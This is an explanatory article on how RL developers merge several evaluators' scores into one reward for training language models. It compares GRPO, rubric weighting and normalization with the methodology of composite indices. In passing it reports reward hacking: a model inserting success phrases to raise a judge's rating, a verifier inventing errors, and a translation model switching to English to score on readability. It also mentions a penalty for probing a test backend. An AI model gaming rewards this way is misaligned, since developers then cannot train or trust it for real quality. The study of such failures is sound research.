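# How Combining Several Evaluators into One Reward Changes What an AI Model Is Trained to Do

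## Why one training reward is made from several evaluators

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its outputs a number, called the reward, and changing the system so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. AI developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a model that solves problems, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. The reward often has more than one source. A program may check the final answer while AI models grade the response's style or safety, and a formula then merges the results into one number. An *evaluator* is anything that scores a response, and a *composite reward* is a reward made from several evaluators' scores.

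When evaluators disagree about which response is best, the merging formula determines which one gets the highest reward. Statisticians who build country rankings such as the United Nations' Human Development Index have worked for decades on the same problem of combining conflicting measures into one score, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

### From prompt to update

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reduce the procedure to a loop. The developer gives the model a prompt. The model, called the *policy* in this role, generates one or more responses, or *rollouts*. Each rollout receives a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable, and the loop repeats with new prompts. Most set-ups also penalize the policy for drifting too far from a reference model,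 typically the version from before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same responses. The penalty is meant to preserve fluent language and discourage *reward hacking*, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

A widely used algorithm for the update step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares rollouts with one another. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and rollout $i$ gets the *advantage*

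$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, every token (word or piece of a word) in it gets the same advantage. Suppose 16 rollouts answer a maths question, 4 of them correctly, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

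The update depends only on how rewards compare within the group, so adding ten points to every reward would change nothing. The evaluators' assessments of a response are reduced to a single number before the update. Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when that number combines several scores.

### The kinds of evaluator, and why one is rarely enough

The simplest evaluator is an automatic check, a program that compares a maths answer with the known solution or runs code against test cases. A *reward model* is a neural network that developers train to score responses, usually using examples of which of two responses people preferred. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model instructed to grade a response, often against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria.

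In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) clearly describes how its training reward came to include more evaluators. Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned from two automatic checks, one for the accuracy of the answer and one for its format. Accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, the company added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language. Its experiments showed that this reward slightly lowered performance. The company kept it because people prefer readable text, so the combined reward included a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for readability.

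Automatic checks are of little use for everyday requests, so DeepSeek-AI also trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, while the safety model also scores the reasoning before it. The company used these two models' scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it had found that longer exposure can lead to reward hacking.

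Developers also add evaluators because a single one has blind spots that the model being trained can find. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment, such as a command line or a website, will respond to an action. A judge rates each prediction on five dimensions, and for part of the data a program also marks it right or wrong. The paper explains that it uses both signals because they address different failure modes. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's rating without making the prediction more accurate but would not affect a program that compares outputs.

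In medicine, law or finance there may be no single correct answer to check. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, set out the usual approach. A judge decides for each criterion $j$ of a rubric whether the response meets it ($V_j = 1$) or not ($V_j = 0$), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Negative weights mark behaviour to avoid, and the denominator counts only the positive weights, so the best possible reward is 1. With weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4, a response that meets the first two criteria and also commits the fault scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4. Very different responses can land on the same reward: one that meets only the first criterion scores 0.5, and so does one that misses it and meets the second and third.

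### What index builders already know

A *composite index* is a published score that merges several indicators, usually to rank countries or institutions. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its main example is the Technology Achievement Index, which combines patents, internet access, schooling and five other statistics. The handbook says that one number is easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but warns that it may hide serious failings in some dimensions.

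Some statisticians think indicators should never be merged into one index, and that the honest thing is to publish them separately in a table. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's expert group on measures beyond GDP took this approach in 2026, when it published a dashboard and proposed no composite index. Reward designers have to merge their evaluators' scores, because the GRPO formula needs one number for each rollout.

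The handbook lists ten steps, four of which are directly relevant to rewards. It treats weighting and aggregation as one step, but they are separate choices, so they have separate rows in the table.

| Step | In a composite index | In a composite reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of indicators | Which statistics represent the concept | Which checks, reward models, judges and criteria score the response |
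| Normalization | Put dollars, years and percentages on a common scale | Put pass/fail results, 1–5 ratings and reward-model scores on a common scale |
| Weighting | How much each indicator counts | The coefficient of each evaluator, or the points for each criterion |
| Aggregation | Arithmetic mean, geometric mean, minimum | Weighted sum, product, or a *gate* that withholds reward unless an evaluator passes |
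| Robustness testing | Recompute the ranking under other reasonable choices | Rescore the same rollouts under other choices, or retrain |

None of these steps has a neutral option. According to the handbook, weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, and giving every indicator the same weight is still a weighting. Index builders must also decide how to handle missing data, and reward designers face the same decision when a judge returns no usable score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* sets the judge's reward to 0 in that case, while the lowest reward for a response the judge can grade is 5.

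### Ranking what exists, searching for what scores

The analogy has a limit. An index ranks things that already exist. A reward guides an optimizer that produces new responses to suit it.

Governments also react to rankings, so the contrast is not absolute. According to OECD guidance, a country has more incentive to improve its weakest scores under a geometric mean than under an arithmetic one. But the Technology Achievement Index originally covered only 72 countries, and no country can test millions of alternatives. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or more than five million responses in total, and each update shifted the model toward the responses that had scored best.

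Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimized against a single imperfect evaluator. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

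More preference data postpones the problem, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is how far the policy may drift from its starting point, measured in KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further drift buys nothing and risks harm. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by about 9%.

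Both studies concern the errors of one evaluator. With a composite reward, a policy can also exploit the combination rule, which can favour a bad response even when every score is right. If a high style score can offset a low safety score, the policy can increase its reward by improving its style without becoming safer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this pattern in medical consultation, where a policy trained on a sum of criteria could miss the decision that mattered and recover the points by giving unrequested advice.

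### Different qualities, or one quality measured with error

Two evaluators may measure different things, as an accuracy check and a safety model do. They may also measure the same thing, each with some error, as when two judges both grade safety.

Index builders distinguish between *formative* and *reflective* models. In a formative model, the indicators make up the concept, $\eta = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i + \zeta$, where $\eta$ is the concept, the $x_i$ are indicators, the $\gamma_i$ are coefficients and $\zeta$ is an error term. Dropping an indicator therefore changes the concept. In a reflective model, the indicators depend on the concept, $x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$, with coefficients $\lambda_i$ and error terms $\varepsilon_i$. Each indicator is then a noisy sign of the same hidden quantity, and any of them could in principle replace another.

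Disagreement between evaluators means something different depending on whether they measure different qualities or the same one. If a response gets 0.95 for accuracy and 0.30 for safety, both scores may be correct, and the designer has to make a value judgement about how far a high score on one quality should make up for a low score on the other. If two safety judges give it 0.95 and 0.30, at least one of them is wrong, and the designer has the statistical problem of estimating how safe the response is. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues caution that this distinction does not by itself dictate a formula, since any combination rule can be applied to either kind of indicator. But it does change what the formula does. Taking the minimum across qualities requires a balanced response, while taking the minimum across judges of one quality guards against a judge who is too generous.

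Repeated measurement is common. When DeepSeek-AI built the data for its helpfulness reward model, it asked a model to compare each pair of responses four times, shuffled which response came first, and averaged the four verdicts. This reduces errors that vary from one reading to the next, but not a *shared error*, which several evaluators make in the same direction on the same response. Plesner and colleagues averaged three reference judges from different vendors when they assessed their trained models, but warned that the judges might still share biases.

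Judges that rate the same quality are also less interchangeable than the reflective model suggests. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on medical questions with fixed rubrics and changed only the judge. The model scored 0.257 on the medical benchmark HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on which of five judges was used. A plain average of two judges' ratings did not beat the better judge alone.

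The two cases can also be hard to tell apart. The OECD handbook mentions an index of e-business readiness in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. That could be one quality counted twice, or two qualities that tend to go together, and we can't tell which from the correlation. The same uncertainty applies to a rubric with one criterion for "clear" and another for "well organized".

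### Three responses under three rules

An invented example shows how much the combination rule can matter. Three evaluators score three responses to the same prompt from 0 to 1 for accuracy, style and safety. Response A scores about the same on all three, B is excellent except on safety, and C is safe but otherwise mediocre.

| Response | Accuracy | Style | Safety | Plain mean | Geometric mean | Safety at least 0.8? |
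|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | **0.700** | No |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | **0.733** | 0.647 | No |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.683 | 0.658 | **Yes** |

B has the highest arithmetic mean at 0.733, followed by A at 0.700 and C at 0.683. A ranks first on the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, because it penalizes uneven scores. Only C meets a minimum safety score of 0.8.

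When GRPO compares the three responses as one group, these rankings can push training in opposite directions. With the plain mean as reward, the advantages are −0.27 for A, +1.34 for B and −1.07 for C, so training makes B more likely. With the geometric mean, they are +1.39, −0.94 and −0.45, so training makes B less likely, even though the evaluators' scores are unchanged. If the safety rule gives C its plain mean as reward and gives A and B zero, C's advantage is +1.41, while A and B both get −0.71 despite their different safety scores of 0.70 and 0.30.

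## Reward combinations that AI developers have published

A few developers publish their reward formula with every coefficient, while others only name the evaluators. Most of the published formulas are weighted sums. Some developers avoid merging scores by sending each prompt to a single evaluator, but they still have to make the trade-off between evaluators elsewhere.

### Two early recipes

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how Meta trained a chat model with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The two qualities sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for a single reward model to learn both. For a prompt $p$ and response $g$, the combined score was

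$$R_c(g \mid p) = \begin{cases} R_s(g \mid p) & \text{if } p \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(g \mid p) < 0.15 \\ R_h(g \mid p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty. On Meta's own safety test, 89% of the responses below the threshold really were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it.

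Only one of the two scores counts at a time. On an ordinary prompt, raising a response's safety score from 0.20 to 0.90 doesn't change its reward. A response that fails the safety threshold can also get a higher reward than a safe one. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05.

OpenAI published a different approach a year later. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour down into short propositions about a response, such as whether it contains an apology or passes judgement on the user. A language model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition was true, and the reward added a weighted sum of these to an ordinary reward model's score:

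$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

The team generated example responses of known quality for each prompt, then fitted the weights $w_i$ so that the total would rank better responses above worse ones by a margin. Fitting the total pushed the rule scores to be large enough to outweigh the reward model where the two disagreed, at least on those examples. The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety against needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. OpenAI has since described a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety.

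### Adding up a rubric

Rubric rewards are now a common kind of weighted sum. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula from Plesner and colleagues without its negative weights, and its judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. Other designs allow partial credit. For example, the judge in *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

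Developers score faults in a response in two ways. Plesner and colleagues give faults a negative weight. Gunjal and colleagues word the criterion positively ("the response avoids misinformation") and give points for meeting it. Under standard GRPO, both methods create the same incentive. Every rollout in a group is scored with the same rubric, so switching methods only adds a constant to the rewards and rescales them, and neither change affects the advantages.

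Clipping breaks this equivalence. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support hospital doctors' decisions, uses the formula with negative weights but clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The formula can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit has an effect. With the earlier rubric's weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4, a response that earns 3 points and commits the fault scores −0.1 before clipping, one that earns nothing and commits the fault scores −0.4, and one that earns nothing without the fault scores 0. After clipping, all three score 0. A response that meets none of the positively weighted criteria therefore gains nothing by dropping the fault.

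The wording of a pitfall criterion can also change whether meeting it should raise or lower the reward. In examples from Gunjal and colleagues, a medical rubric includes the pitfall "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", which is true of a bad response. A science rubric has one that begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume", which a good response satisfies. If a judge reads both literally, giving them weights of the same sign will be wrong for one of them. That may be one reason why removing all the pitfall criteria made no difference in one of the paper's experiments, where the score on the medical benchmark HealthBench was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest another reason, that language models are bad at anticipating which mistakes a response will contain.

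### Letting the judge do the adding

*Explicit aggregation* means scoring each criterion separately and then adding the scores. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the response and the whole list of criteria, then gives a single rating (Gunjal and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10). The criteria have labels such as "Essential" and "Optional", and the judge decides how much each criterion matters.

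Gunjal and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. For the explicit version, the researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

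Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Its relative gain over a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric was as high as 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The paper shows the gap between implicit and explicit aggregation in a chart but gives no number for it in the text. It also says that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

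A second experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench prompts that the researchers kept out of training, has numbers for the implicit version:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Implicit, rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Implicit, rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Implicit, rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

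These results are good evidence for giving the judge a detailed rubric, but much weaker evidence about whether the judge or an explicit weighted sum should combine the scores. The explicit version used only one set of weights, and another set might have done better. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also graded the trained models in the main comparison, so the results could favour whichever method best trained a model to score well with that judge.

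It is also unclear whether the importance labels helped. In a test of rubric design, the full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%, and the same rubrics without the labels led to 38.8%, a difference that may be noise. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, which suggests that the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights.

NVIDIA has moved in the opposite direction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the company trained its chat specialist on the mean of individual rubric scores instead of an overall score. Its account of that training does not compare the two, so it neither supports nor contradicts Gunjal and colleagues' finding.

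Explicit aggregation has the advantage that a designer can calculate how much a missed criterion lowers the reward. If a rubric has one criterion of each type, weighted as above, the total weight is 2.9, and missing the essential criterion lowers the reward by 1.0 / 2.9, or about 0.34. With implicit aggregation, a designer can only estimate the reduction by running the judge on many responses.

### Recipes with published coefficients

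The most fully specified recipe from a large developer is for mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write a proof and then an analysis of its own proof. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks that both parts follow the required format. $R_Y$ is a verifier's grade for the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. $R_Z$ scores the self-analysis. It is the product of two numbers: how close the model's grade for its own proof comes to the verifier's grade, and the same verifier's rating of whether the analysis is sound. A model that presents a worthless proof as perfect gets 0, and one that correctly admits the flaws can get up to 0.24.

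With these weights, a good self-analysis can never make up for a lower proof grade, because one extra grade adds at least 0.38 to the reward and the self-analysis adds at most 0.24. If the two weights sum to 1, this holds whenever the self-analysis weight is below one third. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses the same formula to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra but sets the weights to 1 and 0. As long as the format is correct, both versions give the higher-graded of two proofs the higher reward. The NVIDIA version gives equally graded proofs the same reward, so it does not reward honest self-assessment.

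Shao and colleagues also added an evaluator to fix a flaw in their first verifier, which could earn full reward by predicting the right grade while reporting errors that weren't in the proof. They multiplied its reward by a rating of whether the reported errors were real. The average quality score of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. The same model supplied the extra rating and measured the improvement, though, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning to write what that model rates highly.

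Some rewards have weights at two levels. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) first computes a weighted mean over the criteria for a research report and then combines it with three other scores:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The rubric has the largest coefficient because it is the main measure of content. But if a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, each adds at most 0.05 to the reward, a quarter of what the format score can add. *CLR-voyance* adds its clinical rubric score to the format rewards with a weight of 1 each, so correct formatting adds as much to the reward as meeting every clinical criterion.

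Developers have added fixed penalties to the rewards for models that act in the world. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward for using software tools. The reward is normally $c$, the share of required criteria that the model meets, minus a term for forbidden content. If the model causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes $0.25c - 0.25$. A model that completes the whole task but causes such a side effect gets 0, the same as one that accomplishes nothing and does no harm. An attempt to reach the backend of the test environment gets −0.25, however much of the task the model completes.

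Two other recipes make one score depend on another. NVIDIA's specialist model for video questions loses up to 5% of its reward for long reasoning, but only when the answer is correct. If its reasoning block is malformed, the reward is zero and the training code also replaces the advantage with −5. Under the standard GRPO formula, the lowest possible advantage in a group of 16 is about −3.9, so this format error is penalized more than any wrong answer could be. In *ABot-OCR Technical Report*, Jiang, Gong and colleagues (2026) train a model to convert page images into text. They reward correct formulas, tables and markup only when the text itself is accurate enough, and they normalize each reward separately before adding them together.

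### Sending each prompt to one evaluator

Many developers use several evaluators without merging their scores for the same response. When DeepSeek-AI trained the R1 model discussed earlier, each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the responses to it, although the published reward looks like a sum of reasoning, general and language terms. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* likewise describes sending each training environment's samples to that environment's own checker or reward model. *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses rules, a rubric or both, depending on the task, and converts the result to 0 or 1, so two responses that meet different numbers of criteria can earn the same reward.

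Developers can also use different evaluators in different stages of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one stage on automatically checkable tasks, another on software engineering, and a last one on human preferences. Software engineering has its own stage because its rollouts take much longer to generate.

Under such a design, the developer doesn't need a formula for how much helpfulness is worth relative to safety, but the mix of prompts still affects the balance between them. A safety model has no direct effect on responses to prompts it never scores, and a developer who doubles the share of safety prompts in effect raises the weight on safety.

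The newest pipelines take this further by training separate specialist models and then merging them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than ten specialists serve as teachers for one student model, which learns to match their probabilities for each next token on text that the student has written itself. The student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights have thus moved from the reward to the merging step. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that they typically reflect each specialist's importance, but its account of the method gives no values.

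NVIDIA does publish comparable numbers for Nemotron 3.5 Super. In the first merging stage, it sent 35% of the prompts to the teacher for agent tasks, 25% to the reasoning teacher, 20% to the chat teacher and 15% to a teacher for using image tools. The remaining 5% went to a frozen copy of the student's starting point, to limit how far the student drifted from it. NVIDIA found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, so it used a different mix in the second stage.

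The table compares the recipes that do combine scores for the same response, along with Llama 2's switch.

| Recipe | Evaluators and scales | Weights, and known gaps | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Safety and helpfulness models, 0 to 1 | Threshold of 0.15 | Switch between the two |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | Reward model; probabilities of propositions, 0 to 1 | Fitted to ranked examples | Sum |
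| Gunjal and colleagues, explicit version | Criteria, 0 or 1 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by type | Normalized weighted sum |
| Shao and colleagues | Format, 0 or 1; proof, 0, 0.5 or 1; self-analysis, 0 to 1 | 0.76 for the proof, 0.24 for the self-analysis | Format times weighted sum |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Rubric, 0 to 1; format, citations, search | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | Weighted sum |
| *CLR-voyance* | Rubric, clipped to 0 to 1; format rewards | 1 each | Sum |
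| Nemotron 3.5 Super, tool use | Share of criteria met; prohibitions | Violations give −0.25 to 0 | Sum, with overrides |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, video | Task score; length; reasoning format | Length multiplier from 1.0 to 0.95 | Product, with an override |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, chat | Rubric scores; reasoning length | Equal for rubrics; length penalty described only as small | Mean with a length penalty |
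| Jiang and colleagues | Text accuracy, formulas, tables, markup, 0 to 1 | Inside the formula score, 0.3 for valid code and 0.7 for appearance | Sum, with a threshold on text accuracy |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning and agent tasks | Outcome; length; language consistency | None in the description of this stage | Named terms without a formula |

### What the disclosures leave out

The last row is typical of how some large developers describe their rewards. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists an outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward for reasoning and agent tasks. It also mentions an experimental variant with a reduced length penalty, but doesn't give the size of either penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each additional 10,000 tokens subtracts $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty hardly matters except between two correct answers. At $\lambda = 0.5$,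 a correct answer that takes 30,000 more tokens than a wrong one scores lower than the wrong one.

*GLM-5* (2026) gives reasons for combining several kinds of evaluator. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check, while language-model judges are harder to exploit but noisier. Such reasons don't determine how much each evaluator should count. GLM-5's predecessor, *GLM-4.5* (2025), also combined rules with feedback from people and from models.

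OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, says that the choice and weighting of reward signals shape the final model. It lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response among the factors OpenAI considers, but gives no weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but says such practices are often "only partially documented".

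Developers publish reward formulas more often than tests of alternatives, and those tests tend to concern which evaluators to use. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that a model-based checker for science and mathematics answers beat a simpler rule-based one by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. DeepSeek-AI tested R1 with and without its language reward. Neither experiment kept the same evaluators and changed their weights. Shao and colleagues publish their weights to two decimal places but report no experimental results for other values.

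Little can be inferred from these gaps. Weights that a report omits weren't necessarily equal, and a developer may have tested many combinations and published only the last one. But an outside reader can't work out from a list of evaluators how many extra tokens would offset a correct answer in DeepSeek-V3.2's reward.

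## Putting scores on a common scale

An evaluator's effect on the total depends on the range of its scores as well as its coefficient. If one evaluator's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from −3 to 3, equal coefficients let the second move the total six times as far. Index builders therefore normalize their indicators (put them on a common scale) before weighting them. The OECD handbook introduces this step with the advice to "avoid adding up apples and oranges".

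### The index builders' methods

The handbook lists nine methods, and four of them matter most for rewards. Here $x$ is the score to convert.

| Method | Formula | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | $(x - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$ | The average and spread of the comparison set |
| Min–max | $(x - \min) / (\max - \min)$ | The two most extreme scores |
| Distance to a reference | $x / x_{\text{ref}}$ | One chosen benchmark |
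| Rank | Position of $x$ in the ordering | The number of competitors |

The handbook applies them all to one indicator, the average years of schooling in 23 countries. Four of the countries show how far the results differ:

| Country | Years | Z-score | Min–max | Ratio to the leader | Rank (23 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.0 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23 |
| Finland | 10.0 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 15 |
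| Hungary | 9.1 | −0.31 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 7 |
| Singapore | 7.1 | −1.58 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1 |

Singapore gets zero under min–max, although its people had 59% as much schooling as Americans. Finland and Hungary differ by less than a year of schooling but are eight places apart in the ranking because so many countries fall between them.

Min–max is the most fragile of the four because the lowest and highest scores determine how all the others are rescaled. Suppose a judge rates nine responses from 0.80 to 0.90 and, through a parsing error, gives a tenth response 0. Min–max then squeezes the nine real ratings into the range from 0.89 to 1. If there is no such error and all the ratings run from 0.80 to 0.82, min–max stretches that small range over the whole scale. Z-scores also react to outliers, and the handbook suggests correcting for this when combining the indicators, for example by leaving out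 the best and worst scores. The Environmental Sustainability Index limited the effect of outliers by pulling any value beyond the 2.5th or 97.5th percentile back to that percentile.

Ratios need a scale with a real zero. In one of the handbook's examples, an index averages temperature and humidity after dividing each by the leading country's value. Over a year, one country's index rises from 0.94872 to 0.94875 if temperatures are in Celsius, but falls from 0.96477 to 0.96452 if they are in Fahrenheit. The changes are tiny, but their direction shouldn't depend on the temperature unit. Scores from a reward model trained on pairs of responses also lack a real zero, because the training uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the model equally good, but scores of 2 and 1 would become 7 and 6, so the first would no longer be twice the second.

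Ranks avoid both problems because they discard the distances between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method called GOPO that uses only the order of the rollouts in a group. The argument is that a reward model learns from comparisons, so a gap of 0.6 points may reflect a real difference in some cases and mean nothing in others. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because under the usual statistical model of such comparisons, a gap of 1 point means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. Even then, the gap measures how often people would agree on which response is better, and is weak evidence of how much better it is. The drawback of ranks is that they give four near-identical responses the same spread of scores as four very different ones.

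### Why a point is not always worth a point

Rescaling two evaluators' scores to a 0-to-1 range matches only their endpoints. It doesn't make the scores *commensurable*, which means measured in a common unit. A difference of 0.1 is one criterion on a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, but it may be ten percentage points of estimated probability on a safety classifier. A judge's 1-to-5 rating, converted to the same range, moves in steps of 0.25, so it can't change by 0.1.

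In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score (BLEURT) and a readability score (jReadability) as the reward. Before training, one of the models averaged 0.65 for accuracy and 0.67 for readability, so the two scores looked well matched. After GRPO training, it stopped writing Japanese. One output shown in the paper, a simple English sentence, scored 0.57 for accuracy and 0.99 for readability, while a real Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.69 and 0.40. Writing English lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points but raised readability by 0.59, so the reward strongly favoured not translating, by 1.56 to 1.09.

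Z-scores would have reduced the readability score's advantage here by making one standard deviation of readability count as much as one standard deviation of accuracy. There is no general reason to want the two to count equally. Suppose all the responses are about equally safe but vary a lot in style. A trivial difference in safety would then count as much as a large difference in style, because each is one standard deviation.

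Normalizing can also do harm when the scores already share a unit. Every indicator in the e-business readiness index mentioned earlier is a percentage of firms, and the handbook advises against normalizing such indicators. A rubric of pass/fail criteria is similar because its points already set how much each criterion counts.

### The same three responses, normalized

The three invented responses from the start show how much the combined score depends on this step. Response A scored 0.70 for accuracy, style and safety alike, B scored 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, and C scored 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95. Suppose the designer cares most about safety and gives it a weight of 1.5, and gives the other two a weight of 1 each. The table shows the weighted mean after each kind of normalization, using only these three responses as the comparison set.

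| Normalization | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.671 | 0.721 | C, A, B |
| Ratio to the best score | 0.737 | 0.707 | 0.759 | C, A, B |
| Min–max | 0.472 | 0.571 | 0.429 | B, A, C |
| Z-score | −0.04 | 0.19 | −0.15 | B, A, C |
| Rank (3 is best) | 2.00 | 2.14 | 1.86 | B, A, C |

Three of the methods rank the unsafe response first and the safe one last, the reverse of the order without normalization. The weights and the evaluators' scores are the same in every row.

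The arithmetic behind the z-score row is short. Writing $\sigma_k$ for evaluator $k$'s standard deviation and $w_k$ for its weight, the normalized sum is

$$\sum_k w_k \frac{x_k - \text{mean}_k}{\sigma_k} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,(x_k - \text{mean}_k)$$

so z-scoring amounts to replacing each weight $w_k$ with $w_k/\sigma_k$. The standard deviations here are 0.184 for accuracy, 0.147 for style and 0.268 for safety. Safety varies most, so it shrinks most. Relative to accuracy, its weight drops from 1.5 to 1.03, while the weight of style rises from 1 to 1.25. The designer would have to set the safety weight to about 2 to put C back in first place.

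Which order is right depends on what the designer meant by 1.5. If the designer meant that 0.1 of safety is worth 0.15 of accuracy, the first row is right. If the designer didn't know how the evaluators use their scales and meant only that safety matters somewhat more, the z-score row is just as defensible.

### Fixed anchors and moving companions

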